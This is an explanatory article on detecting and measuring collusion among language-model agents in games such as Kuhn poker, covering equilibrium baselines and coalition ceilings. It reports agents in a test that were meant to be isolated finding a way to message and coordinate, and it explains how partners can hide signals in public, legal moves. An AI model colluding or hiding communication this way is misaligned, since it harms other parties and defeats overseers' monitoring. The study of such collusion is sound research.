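# Measuring collusion by language-model agents in imperfect-information games

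## Collusion in games with hidden information

Collusion occurs when two or more players deliberately cooperate to benefit themselves and harm the others, in a game whose rules make all players opponents. Poker rooms, auctioneers and financial regulators have long dealt with collusion among people, and it now also arises among agents built on large language models, programs that read and write text and that developers increasingly deploy together. Researchers often study collusion in games because the rules specify what each player sees, which moves are legal and how each outcome is scored. Without such rules, it is hard to tell whether two agents gained by harming a third, and harder to measure how much they gained.

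Agents have also coordinated outside games. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation during a test found a way to exchange messages and then coordinated with one another.

In games with imperfect information, players must move without seeing the whole state. Poker is one example, as are most auctions and negotiations, but chess is not.

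### Kuhn poker

A very small version of poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, contains nearly everything needed to explain the theory. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one private card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King. The third card stays out of play. The first player either checks, which adds no chips, or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. A player facing a bet must call (match the chip) or fold (give up the pot). If neither player folds, the higher card wins the pot. One player always finishes the hand ahead by one or two chips and the other behind by the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

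In Kuhn poker, a first player who holds the Queen, checks, and then faces a bet cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. These two game states form an information set, which is the set of all states that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. Each player has six information sets, one for each of the three cards at each of two decision points. A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each legal action at each information set, and the same probabilities must apply to every state in the set because the player cannot distinguish them. Each information set has two legal actions, so six probabilities fully describe a player's policy.

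Once both players' policies are fixed, the expected payoff is an average over the possible deals and the players' random choices. Suppose the first player never opens with a bet and, when facing one, always calls with the King, calls one time in three with the Queen, and never calls with the Jack. Suppose the second player, after a check, always bets with the King, bluffs one time in three with the Jack, and checks with the Queen. If the first player did open with a bet, the second would call with each card as often as the first player does.

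| First player's card | Second player's card | Course of the hand | First player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | The King bets, the Jack folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | The Jack bluffs one time in three; the Queen calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | The King bets; the Queen calls one time in three | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | The Jack bluffs one time in three and the King calls | +4/3 |
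| King | Queen | Both check | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely, so with these policies the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to the second player.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most against the fixed policies of the others. Suppose the second player always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack with probability *b*. If the first player holds the Queen and faces a bet, folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, and these hands occur in the ratio *b* to 1, so calling is worth 2(*b* − 1)/(*b* + 1) on average. This is greater than −1 exactly when *b* is greater than one third, so the best response is to always call when *b* is above one third, always fold when it is below, and do either when it is equal.

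Under the policies in the table, the second player bluffs just often enough that the first gains nothing by calling more or less often, and the first calls just often enough that the second gains nothing by changing how often it bluffs. Neither player can gain by changing its policy at any other information set either. The policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only its own.

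In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe because it guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff in expectation, whatever the opponent does. As Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) emphasise in *AlphaExploitem*, a player who follows it gives up the extra money that could have been taken from an opponent who makes mistakes. The two players also have no reason to collude, since whatever one gains the other loses. With a third player, collusion becomes possible and an equilibrium policy is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Equilibrium rules out only profitable changes by one player at a time, so two players who change their policies together may be able to push the third below its equilibrium payoff.

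An equilibrium of Kuhn poker can be derived in a page of algebra. For larger games, researchers often approximate one with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2008. The program plays the game against itself over many rounds. After each round it calculates, for every action at every information set, how much more the player would have earned there by taking that action than by following its current policy. It multiplies this difference by the probability that chance and the other players' moves would lead to that information set if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the method is called "counterfactual". The running total is the regret for that action. In the next round the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, and over time the average of its policies approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player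 zero-sum games. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, point out that this guarantee does not hold with three players, although CFR policies have done well in such games in practice. Full-size poker requires a further approximation, because the program must first merge many information sets to make the game small enough to solve.

### A language model as a player

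These definitions allow any kind of player, including a language model if someone converts the game into text and the model's text into moves. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe the agent as a function from a context to a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), followed by a classifier that assigns the string to one of the legal actions.

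In Kuhn poker, the context, or prompt, would hold the rules, the player's card and the betting so far. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling procedure draws one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. A parser then reads the reply as a check, a bet, a call or a fold. The probability of betting at that information set is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that the parser reads as "bet". The action probabilities at every information set together form a policy in the sense above, whether or not anything like strategic thought produced them. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) uses the same notation for *Liar's Bar*, a card game in which players lay cards face down and may lie about what they are. Each agent's policy gives the probability of playing certain cards or challenging the previous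 player, given its hand, the target card of the round and the public history.

An agent's policy depends on its model, prompt, sampling settings and parser together, so changing any of them can produce a different player. For example, if the model garbles one reply in twenty and the parser treats every unreadable reply as a fold, the agent will sometimes fold the King. If one particular opponent made the bet, the fold looks like a deliberate favour to that opponent.

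If the prompt keeps a record of earlier hands, the agent can condition on much more than the current information set. In the fortieth hand, for example, it can return a favor from the twelfth. The unit of analysis should then be the whole session, which is a far larger game than a single hand. Many commercial models also do not provide token probabilities, so an experimenter often has to estimate a policy by giving the model the same prompt many times. If the agent takes an action one time in three, a hundred independent samples at a single information set estimate that frequency with a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

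### Colluding and cheating

Mazrooei and colleagues define collusion as two or more parties deliberately cooperating to the detriment of the others. They distinguish it from cheating, which uses actions or information that the rules deny players, as when two players show each other their private cards. Colluders act within the rules. In their example, a poker player raises after every raise by a partner, regardless of the cards the player holds. Together the raises double the pressure on the other players, who fold more often and leave the pot to the pair.

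A secret message channel counts as cheating under this distinction because it changes the partners' information sets. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments, the channel lets each partner see the other's latest message but changes nothing about the moves, the scoring or what the other players observe. Their other tool, which gives both partners private strategic advice, also changes the information sets. Zeng and Rudzicz call the result collusion, and much of the literature on language models uses the word just as broadly.

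How to measure collusion depends partly on whether the colluders share hidden information or only favour each other with legal moves. In three-player Kuhn poker with a four-card deck, a player who sees only their own card must consider six possible deals of the remaining cards to the other two players. If the player also sees a partner's card, only two possibilities remain for the third player's card. Partners who share cards can therefore follow policies that are unavailable in the original game, and a limit calculated for legal colluders may underestimate what they could earn. Colluders who only use legal moves to favour each other do not gain this extra information, so one can study them with the original game tree.

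In a borderline case, two players might agree beforehand that a certain pattern of bets means "I hold the King". Everybody can see the bets, and making them is legal, so using the code is collusion under Mazrooei and colleagues' definition, even though it conveys the same information as a glimpse of the card. Unlike a glimpse, the signal requires the player to pay for a bet.

### A definition by payoffs

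*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) offers a general formal definition of collusion for learning agents that avoids the word "deliberately", which is awkward to apply to software. The definition is stated for partially observable stochastic games, a broad class in which players receive incomplete observations of a state that changes as they act.

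The definition compares two joint policies, each of which specifies how every player behaves. Call the reference π and the suspect one π′, and write U for a player's expected payoff. Name a group of at least two colluders and a separate, non-empty group of victims. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if

- U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and
- U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, π and π′ are both Nash equilibria. Such an arrangement needs no enforcement, because no colluder would gain by deviating alone. The condition also ensures that the reference is stable. When two players collude in a three-player game, the victim is the remaining player. In larger games, the definition requires only that the named victims lose, so other outsiders may be unharmed.

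Common accounts of collusion have three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at somebody else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues keep only the third, for reasons that Rose and colleagues set out. The harm is the same whether or not the agreement is secret, and Foxabbott and colleagues do not want to presuppose that an artificial system has intentions. This makes collusion easier to measure, because the record includes payoffs but not intentions.

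The main drawback of this convenient definition is that honest players can satisfy it by accident, because the two inequalities don't hold the outsider's policy fixed. Suppose that in a three-player game the outsider starts to play badly, perhaps because a longer prompt confuses the model. If the other two play exactly as before and both pick up some of the lost chips, the new joint policy is weakly collusive relative to the old one. Mazrooei and colleagues had a related worry, and included "accidental colluders" in their simulated poker population. These were poor players who always favoured the neighbour on one side, whoever sat there.

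A payoff test also misses some collusion. It does not count a pair that conspires and fails. It also excludes a pair in which one partner sacrifices chips so that the other wins more and the two settle up after the game, because the first inequality must hold for each colluder separately. Comparing the coalition's total payoff instead fixes this second problem, and it suits poker, where partners can split their winnings.

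Rose and colleagues raise other objections to defining collusion by payoffs. Such a definition assumes that each agent has a known utility, and they doubt that language models have coherent ones. Its strong form also relies on equilibria that these agents may never play. The definition treats colluders and victims as fixed groups, which fits badly when agents change sides. It also does not require communication, and they consider agents that do not communicate to be only coordinating. Under their own working definition, which does not use payoffs, a group colludes if its members have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by watching one another's moves, and all of them then take an action that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, has labelled harmful.

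This approach seems better for open-ended deployments, where the harmed party may not be a player. The objection about utility is much weaker in a card game, because the rules award points and one can compare scores without claiming that the agents care about them. The objection to equilibrium is harder to answer. Zeng and Rudzicz accept it and test only for weak collusion, because language-model agents need not play Nash equilibria and checking for one would take a separate analysis. Any payoff measure also has trouble when agents change sides. If A and B collude against C in one hand, and A and C collude against B in the next, an average over the session can hide both episodes.

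### What a measurement has to settle

A payoff comparison needs an accurate baseline for what the coalition would have earned together without colluding. Raw winnings do not provide one. In the poker simulation of Mazrooei and colleagues, the two colluders among the weaker agents lost about 12 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, averaged over all the tables at which they sat, while a weak agent that never colluded lost almost 15. Anyone looking for colluders only among the winners would have missed the weak pair.

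A gain over the baseline also needs a scale, because a tenth of a chip per hand may be small in one game and nearly everything a pair could extract in another. The natural scale is the coalition's ceiling, the most it can guarantee itself against outsiders who respond as well as they can.

Stability separates weak from strong collusion. If a member could earn more by betraying its partner, the collusion needs something to sustain it, such as repeated play or pooled winnings. If an outsider could recover its losses by changing policy, the colluders' gain may last only until the outsider does so.

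Attribution is the hardest of the four. Two players can profit together through luck, skill or a third player's blunders, and a measurement has to separate these from cooperation. Rose and colleagues' stricter definition requires that the agent receiving a message would not have made the harmful move without it. They drop this condition in practice because testing it requires rerunning events without the message, which a monitor of live systems often cannot do. An experimenter usually can do this in a game. A control arm with the same agents and rules, but without the suspected means of colluding, shows how much of the pair's gain remains.

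## The equilibrium payoff as a baseline

An analyst can't observe what a colluding pair would have earned by playing honestly, so the baseline needs another source. The natural first choice is a Nash equilibrium, which an analyst can compute from the rules without any record of honest games. In equilibrium, every player does as well as it can for itself against the others, so nobody sacrifices chips to help someone else or makes a blunder that could be mistaken for help. Language models often play worse than this, but an equilibrium still shows what each player would earn under the rules if everyone played that way. Whether it gives a single figure depends on the number of players.

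### Two players, one value

Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has two equilibria. Player 1 uses policy *x* and Player 2 uses *y* in one of them, and they use *x′* and *y′* in the other. Write *u* for Player 1's expected payoff, so that Player 2 receives −*u*. Then

- *u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x′*, *y*), because *x* is a best response to *y*, and
- *u*(*x′*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x′*, *y′*), because *y′* is a best response to *x′* and so leaves Player 1 as little as possible.

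Player 1's payoff is therefore at least as high in the *x*, *y* equilibrium as in the other. Swapping the two equilibria in the argument gives the opposite inequality, so the two payoffs are equal. The payoff from pairing *x′* with *y* lies between them, so it must be the same, which makes this pairing an equilibrium as well. Each player can thus pick any equilibrium policy without knowing which one the opponent picked.

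Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria, one for each value of *g*, the probability that Player 1 opens with a bet when holding the King. In each equilibrium, Player 1 also opens with a bet when holding the Jack with probability *g*/3 and calls with the Queen with probability (1 + *g*)/3. The policies worked out earlier are the case *g* = 0. Player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average in every equilibrium, so the baseline does not depend on which one the players use.

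The argument for a single value fails with three or more players. Its second step assumes that whatever is best for Player 2 is worst for Player 1, but Player 2's best response can now take chips from Player 3 instead, and may even help Player 1.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

The three-player version adds an Ace to the deck and otherwise follows the rules of the two-player game. Players take turns checking or betting until someone bets, and then the other two call or fold in turn. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example in which Players 1, 2 and 3 hold the Queen, King and Ace. Players 1 and 2 check, Player 3 bets, Player 1 folds and Player 2 calls. Player 3 wins the five-chip pot for a profit of three chips, while Player 1 loses one and Player 2 loses two.

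Each of the three players can face four betting situations with each of four cards, so 48 probabilities describe their policies. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) showed that 21 of these can take only one value in equilibrium wherever the situation arises. For example, a player never calls a bet with the Jack and always calls with the Ace. For the other 27, the paper gives an infinite family of solutions.

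In one of the simplest, which we can call the quiet equilibrium, the players behave as follows:

- Players 1 and 2 always check if nobody has bet.
- After two checks, Player 3 always bets with the Ace, bluffs half the time with the Queen, and otherwise checks.
- After any bet, the next player calls only with the Ace. The last player to respond calls with the Ace and, if the other player folded, half the time with the King.

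There are 24 equally likely deals, six for each card that Player 3 can hold. Adding up the expected payoffs over each group of six gives the following totals in chips.

| Player 3's card | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | +3 | +3 | −6 |
| Queen | +2.5 | +3.5 | −6 |
| King | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ace | −6 | −7 | +13 |
| All 24 deals | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

Dividing by 24 gives a loss of 1/48 of a chip per hand for each of Players 1 and 2, and a gain of 1/24 for Player 3. Acting last is an advantage, because Player 3 sees two checks before deciding whether to bet.

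Now suppose only Player 2 changes its policy. After Player 1 checks, Player 2 bets half the time with the Ace and a quarter of the time with the Queen. When Player 3 bets and Player 1 folds, Player 2 calls with the King three-quarters of the time instead of half. The three players' policies still belong to the family that Szafron and colleagues found, so they form another equilibrium, the bluffing equilibrium. Player 2 still loses 1/48 of a chip per hand, but its change moves 1/96 of a chip per hand from Player 1, who now loses 1/32, to Player 3, who now wins 5/96.

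Chips move from Player 1 to Player 3 mainly because Player 2 bets the Ace. When Player 2 checks the Ace, Player 3 sometimes bluffs with the Queen and loses an extra chip. When Player 2 bets the Ace, Player 3 folds, and Player 1 sometimes calls with the King and loses the extra chip instead. Player 2 collects the same amount either way. Player 2 also has to bluff with the Queen, or Player 1 would stop calling with the King. Over the 24 deals, the Ace bets move half a chip from Player 1 to Player 3, and the Queen bluffs move a quarter of a chip back.

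Player 2 can transfer any amount between zero and 1/96 by betting less often. Szafron and colleagues prove that, throughout their family of equilibria, Player 2's payoff is fixed and Player 2 alone controls how the rest is divided between the other two. Billingham (2017) completely solved an even smaller three-player game in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* and found that one player can again transfer profit between the other two without changing its own if the starting pot is large enough.

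### When an innocent choice looks like favouritism

With three players, the baseline for a pair can be a range. It also matters whether the players chose compatible equilibria, because policies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together. Szafron and colleagues give an example. In some of their equilibria, Player 3 bluffs with the Jack rather than the Queen, and Player 2 can then sometimes call with the Queen without losing on average. But if Player 3 is bluffing with the Queen instead, then when Player 2 holds the Queen, Player 3 can only be betting with the Ace, and every call loses another chip.

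The table compares this mismatch with the two equilibria described above, in ninety-sixths of a chip per hand.

| Policies | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Players 1 and 2 | Players 1 and 3 | Players 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet equilibrium | −2 | −2 | +4 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| Bluffing equilibrium | −3 | −2 | +5 | −5 | +2 | +3 |
| Mismatched policies | −2 | −3 | +5 | −5 | +3 | +2 |

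If an analyst takes the quiet equilibrium as the baseline but the players use the bluffing one, Players 2 and 3 appear to have raised their joint payoff by half and lowered Player 1's payoff. This would not be collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, which requires every colluder to gain, because Player 2 gains nothing. It would be collusion if judged by the pair's total payoff, and even strong collusion, because both sets of policies are equilibria. Yet Player 2 may have no interest in Player 3 and may just have learned one equilibrium policy instead of another.

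The mismatch is a different kind of false alarm. Players 1 and 3 earn +3 together without cooperating, because Player 2 has prepared for an opponent who bluffs with a different card. This looks like a clear gain over a well-defined baseline, since the two earn +2 together in every equilibrium of the family.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the same coordination problem with the Lemonade Stand game, in which three players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium alone and takes its own place in it, the points will probably not be evenly spaced, and two players may end up close together even though neither made a mistake.

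In three-player Kuhn poker, the range of equilibrium payoffs is narrow compared with the luck of the cards. A pair's payoff per hand has a standard deviation of about 1.5 chips, so the standard error of its average takes roughly 20,000 hands to fall to 1/96 of a chip. An experimenter who only compares scores over a few hundred hands is unlikely to notice the choice of equilibrium. The choice matters more if the experimenter estimates the agents' policies and calculates the payoffs from the game tree, which removes the luck of the deal.

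The range is at least 1/96 wide and could also be wider, because Szafron and colleagues leave open whether the game has equilibria outside their family. There is little reason to expect larger games to be simpler. Billingham (2018), in *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, traced how the equilibria change with the size of the starting pot and found a very complex structure even with a small number of cards.

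### Computing an equilibrium

For a two-player zero-sum game, a computer can find an equilibrium in time that grows moderately with the size of the game. No known method does this for three-player games in general, and computer scientists have strong theoretical reasons to doubt that one exists. Computers can still find equilibria in small three-player games.

Ganzfried solves three-player Kuhn poker by writing the definition of equilibrium as a system of equations and inequalities. For each possible sequence of a player's actions, the system has one variable for the sequence's probability and another for how far it falls short of the player's best alternative. In equilibrium the product of the two must be zero, because a player only uses sequences that do as well as its best alternative. The conditions are nonlinear because they multiply the players' probabilities together, so a commercial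 optimiser has to search for a solution by repeatedly splitting the variables' ranges into smaller ones.

This search works badly if some variables have no upper limit. An earlier version of the method failed to solve the full game in 24 hours, and a new run without limits found nothing in five minutes. Ganzfried derived limits from the game's payoffs, and all eight combinations he tried then produced an equilibrium in under 17 seconds, the fastest in 0.64 seconds. He also checked that no player could gain as much as a trillionth of a chip by deviating alone. However, each run produces only one equilibrium, so it does not show how wide the range is. The game tree is also tiny, with 601 nodes.

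For larger games, analysts usually use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the self-play method introduced earlier. In any finite game, CFR drives each player's average regret towards zero, so no single fixed policy would have done noticeably better against the policies the opponents used in each round. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies therefore approach an equilibrium. With three players, Player 1's regret depends on which policies Players 2 and 3 used in the same rounds. Averaging each player's policy separately loses these combinations, so the three averages may not be good responses to one another.

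Abou Risk and Szafron (2010), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, tested how much this matters. They ran CFR for 100 million rounds, then computed a best response for each player in turn while holding the other two players' policies fixed. In three-player Kuhn poker, switching to the best response gained a player only 0.0017 antes per hand on average, so CFR had come very close to an equilibrium. In three-player Leduc hold'em, a somewhat larger game with eight cards, two betting rounds and one shared card, the gains were between 0.11 and 0.13 antes per hand. With a baseline that far from equilibrium, a player could gain a tenth of an ante per hand by playing better on its own, and this gain could be mistaken for collusion.

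Newer versions of CFR do better. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of a CFR algorithm and kept the versions that came closest to equilibrium. In three-player Leduc hold'em, the resulting algorithm brought the average gain from deviating alone below 0.001 within 1,000 rounds, while most of the existing variants levelled off at higher values. This is an observation about one game, not a guarantee, but an analyst who can compute best responses can use them to check how close the result is to equilibrium, and so does not need a guarantee in advance.

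Even that check is infeasible in full-size poker. Pluribus, the best-known program for more than two players, plays well but is not known to be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm built it for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and aimed to beat people consistently rather than to satisfy any particular game-theoretic definition. Pluribus computed a basic policy by CFR self-play in eight days on a single 64-core server, then refined it by searching ahead during play. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths.

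In a second experiment, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Brown and Sandholm point out that the copies could not intentionally collude, because Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents and does not know who they are. Identical agents can therefore beat a weaker player through skill alone, even when their scores look like the result of collusion.

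A program of this kind can still provide a baseline. Mazrooei and colleagues, for example, used CFR policies for the honest players in their simulated poker. Such a baseline measures only what the pair would have earned by playing like the program, so part of any gain over it may come from one player finding a better policy without a partner's help.

### Equilibria that no group wants to leave

Nash equilibrium considers only one player's change of policy at a time, so a stricter definition might give a better baseline. In a strong Nash equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959, no group of players can change their policies together so that every member gains while the other players keep theirs. Where such an equilibrium exists and is used as the honest baseline, colluders can't all gain by deviating from it together.

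The odd-one-out game, described by Abou Risk and Szafron, shows why there is often no such equilibrium. Three players each put in one unit and privately choose heads or tails. If all three match, they take back their units. Otherwise, the two who match take back their units and split the third player's. If everyone chooses heads or tails with equal probability, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and everyone's expected payoff is zero. But if two players agree to choose heads and the third still chooses at random, the third is the odd one out half the time. The third player then loses half a unit on average, and the partners gain a quarter each.

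No other set of policies resists this kind of agreement. Two players can always agree on the side that the third chooses less often, and each then gains at least a quarter of a unit on average. For every such agreement to be unattractive, at least two of the three players must already earn a quarter or more, so the third loses at least half a unit. No player can lose that much in a Nash equilibrium, because when the other two choose independently, either "both heads" or "both tails" has a probability of at most one quarter, and the player can choose the side that loses only in that case. The odd-one-out game therefore has no strong Nash equilibrium.

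Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a weaker condition in 1987. A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to resist joint deviations that are themselves stable, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition would want to break the agreement. If two players have agreed on heads and the third chooses at random, a partner who switches to tails expects to lose a quarter of a unit instead of gaining a quarter. The agreement is therefore stable, and the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium either.

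Both definitions count a group's deviation only if every member gains. If partners can share their winnings, as they can in poker, their total only has to rise, so the condition is even harder for an equilibrium to meet. Every equilibrium in the family for three-player Kuhn poker fails it. If Player 2 transfers less than the full 1/96 from Player 1 to Player 3, Players 2 and 3 can raise their total by having Player 2 transfer more. If Player 2 transfers anything, Players 1 and 2 can raise their total by stopping the transfer.

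This has a general explanation in three-player zero-sum games. To resist all three pairs, an equilibrium must give each pair at least as much as that pair could earn jointly against the third player's policy. The three pairs' equilibrium payoffs sum to zero, because the sum counts each player twice and the game is zero-sum. If the amounts the pairs could earn jointly add up to more than zero, no equilibrium can resist all three pairs. In the odd-one-out game, each pair can earn at least half a unit, for a total of at least one and a half. In games where collusion is profitable, an analyst should therefore expect to work with an ordinary Nash equilibrium that some pair could gain by leaving.

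### Using an equilibrium baseline

An analyst should report the pair's lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs whenever both are known, and count only what exceeds the highest as a gain. In three-player Kuhn poker, this means comparing the combined payoff of Players 2 and 3 with 3/96 of a chip per hand rather than 2/96. This cautious rule misses some favouritism, because a pair can favour each other and still earn a payoff within the range. The coalition ceiling also helps readers judge the size of the range, since 1/96 of a chip is small if a pair could extract ten times as much.

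Rotating the seats removes much of the problem. Abou Risk and Szafron deal the same cards six times, once for each way of seating three agents, and average the results, which also cancels much of the luck. If all three agents use the same equilibrium in every seating, no matter which one, the seat advantages cancel and the baseline is exactly zero for every agent and every pair.

Rotating the seats cannot cancel the effect of a policy that depends on who sits where. Suppose A and B are partners. Whichever of them is Player 2 uses the bluffing policy when its partner is Player 3 and the quiet policy when its partner is Player 1. All three agents are in equilibrium in every hand, yet the pair gains an average of 1/288 of a chip per hand from the outsider. An innocent preference for one equilibrium would not change with the partner's seat. The experimenter should therefore keep the results for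 each seating as well as the average, and compare how often the same agent bets with the same card when different agents sit behind it.

An experiment's report should also specify which equilibrium it uses, because with three players neither "the Nash payoff" nor the name of the algorithm is enough to identify it. Szafron and colleagues found their family of equilibria by comparing the solutions that a version of CFR produced from different random seeds, so the same program can give different baselines on different runs. The report should include the policies themselves, or at least the payoff for each seat, the solver, the seed, and the most that any player could gain by deviating alone. Where there is a choice, Szafron and colleagues recommend that Player 2 bluff equally often with the Jack and the Queen, and that Player 3 never bluff with the Jack. These policies protect a player when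 the others follow different equilibria from the family.

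## How much a colluding pair could gain

An equilibrium gives the bottom of the scale for measuring collusion, and the coalition ceiling gives the top. The coalition ceiling is the most that two partners can guarantee themselves, and it depends on what they can share.

### The odd-one-out game

Three players choose heads or tails at the same time. A player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them 1, and if all three match, nobody pays. The stakes are twice those in the version described earlier. Call the partners A and B and the outsider C. The table shows the partners' total payoff.

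| A and B choose | C chooses heads | C chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0 | +2 |
| Both tails | +2 | 0 |
| One of each | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, one partner is always alone. That partner pays 1 to the other, which leaves the pair's total unchanged, and 1 to C.

If everyone chooses heads half the time, A and B match in half the rounds. Together they earn an average of 1 when they match and lose 1 when they differ, so their total averages 0. The players are in identical positions, so each also averages 0.

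Now let A choose heads with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, independently of each other. The pair's expected total is

- 2 − 3(*p* + *q*) + 4*pq* if C chooses heads, and
- 4*pq* − (*p* + *q*) if C chooses tails.

C can pick whichever of heads and tails gives the pair less. If *s* = *p* + *q*, then 4*pq* is never more than *s*². When *s* is at least 1, the pair gets at most (*s* − 1)(*s* − 2) against heads, which is never positive because *s* cannot exceed 2. When *s* is below 1, the pair gets at most *s*(*s* − 1) against tails, which is also never positive. Partners who choose independently therefore cannot guarantee more than 0.

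Suppose instead that A and B toss a coin that C cannot see, and both choose the side it shows. They always match, and C differs from them half the time whatever it does. C pays 2 when it differs, so it loses 1 per round on average and each partner earns 0.5. The pair cannot guarantee an average total of more than 1 per round, because if C chooses at random, the pair's total averages +1 when A and B match and −1 when they differ.

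The partners have to hide the coin from C. If they always chose heads, they would still match every time, but C could choose heads too and pay nothing. The partners don't need to communicate during play, because a random list of heads and tails made before the session works just as well as a coin.

### What the partners can share

Researchers usually treat such pairs as a team that pools its payoffs and faces a single outsider. If the partners share nothing after choosing their policies, the solution is a team-maxmin equilibrium, which Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced in 1997. The partners choose the two policies that guarantee the highest total payoff, but each randomises independently. According to the summary in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), von Stengel and Koller showed that this total is unique and that no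 equilibrium of the team game is better for the team. In the odd-one-out game, the total is 0.

The partners can do better if they agree on a plan before the deal. Together they prepare a list of policy pairs and draw one pair at random, and each partner then follows its own policy from that pair. Gabriele Farina and colleagues called this ex ante coordination in a 2018 paper. It raises the ceiling to 1 in the odd-one-out game.

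Messages during play are the most powerful form of sharing. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) models them as a mediator. The partners report what they observe to the mediator, which recommends their actions as the game proceeds. The ceiling in the odd-one-out game stays at 1 because the partners observe nothing worth reporting.

Each form of sharing allows everything that the weaker forms allow, so its ceiling is at least as high as theirs. In a three-player zero-sum game, none of these ceilings can be lower than the pair's total payoff in any Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, the outsider is playing its best response, and whatever it gains the pair loses, so the pair's equilibrium policies guarantee them their equilibrium total. The team-maxmin value is the highest total that any two independent policies can guarantee, so it must be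 at least as high.

How much each form adds varies widely between games. In one of Celli and Gatti's examples, here with ten options, the outsider secretly picks a number and the partners score 1 if both name it. Independent guesses succeed one time in a hundred, and a random guess the partners agree on beforehand succeeds one time in ten. Messages during the game add nothing more, since neither partner has seen the number. In another of their examples, one partner sees the number but cannot act, and the other has to name it. Planning in advance doesn't help here, and the pair succeeds one time in ten, but with a single message it succeeds every time. Celli and Gatti also tested randomly generated games, where teams did only slightly worse without communication.

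A plan can also let partners exchange secrets in public. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which A sees a random bit and publicly announces one bit, and then B and C each guess the original. A and B are partners, and they win a point if B is right and C is wrong, and lose a point otherwise. Without coordination, C learns everything B does from the announcement, and the pair's value is −1/2. But if A and B privately toss a coin beforehand, they can agree that A tells the truth after heads and lies after tails. B then always recovers the bit, while C learns nothing and guesses right half the time, so the pair's value rises to 0. Poker partners could disguise a betting code in the same way, with bets that are all public and legal but that an outsider couldn't decode without the key.

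### The ceiling as a linear program

With a plan agreed in advance, finding the ceiling is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear. A joint plan specifies one definite action for each partner at each of its information sets. The unknowns are the probabilities with which the pair draws each joint plan. The odd-one-out game has four joint plans, HH, HT, TH and TT, where the first letter is A's choice and the second is B's. Writing *x* for their probabilities, the pair maximises a guaranteed total *v* subject to

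- 2*x*(TT) − *x*(HT) − *x*(TH) ≥ *v*, in case C chooses heads,
- 2*x*(HH) − *x*(HT) − *x*(TH) ≥ *v*, in case C chooses tails, and
- the four probabilities being non-negative and summing to 1.

Adding the first two lines shows that *v* is at most 1, and the pair reaches 1 by playing HH half the time and TT the other half. If the partners randomised independently, *x*(HH) would have to equal *p* times *q*. Such products make the problem non-linear, so the team-maxmin value is awkward to compute even in small games. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) notes that the optimal probabilities can be irrational with only two teammates and three different payoffs.

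The linear program is simple to write down, but it has a variable for every joint plan. In three-player Kuhn poker with four cards, each partner has 16 information sets with two actions each, so there are 2³² joint plans, more than four billion. With twelve cards there are 2⁹⁶. Many of these plans differ only in choices that never arise, but even without the duplicates, the number grows exponentially with the size of the game.

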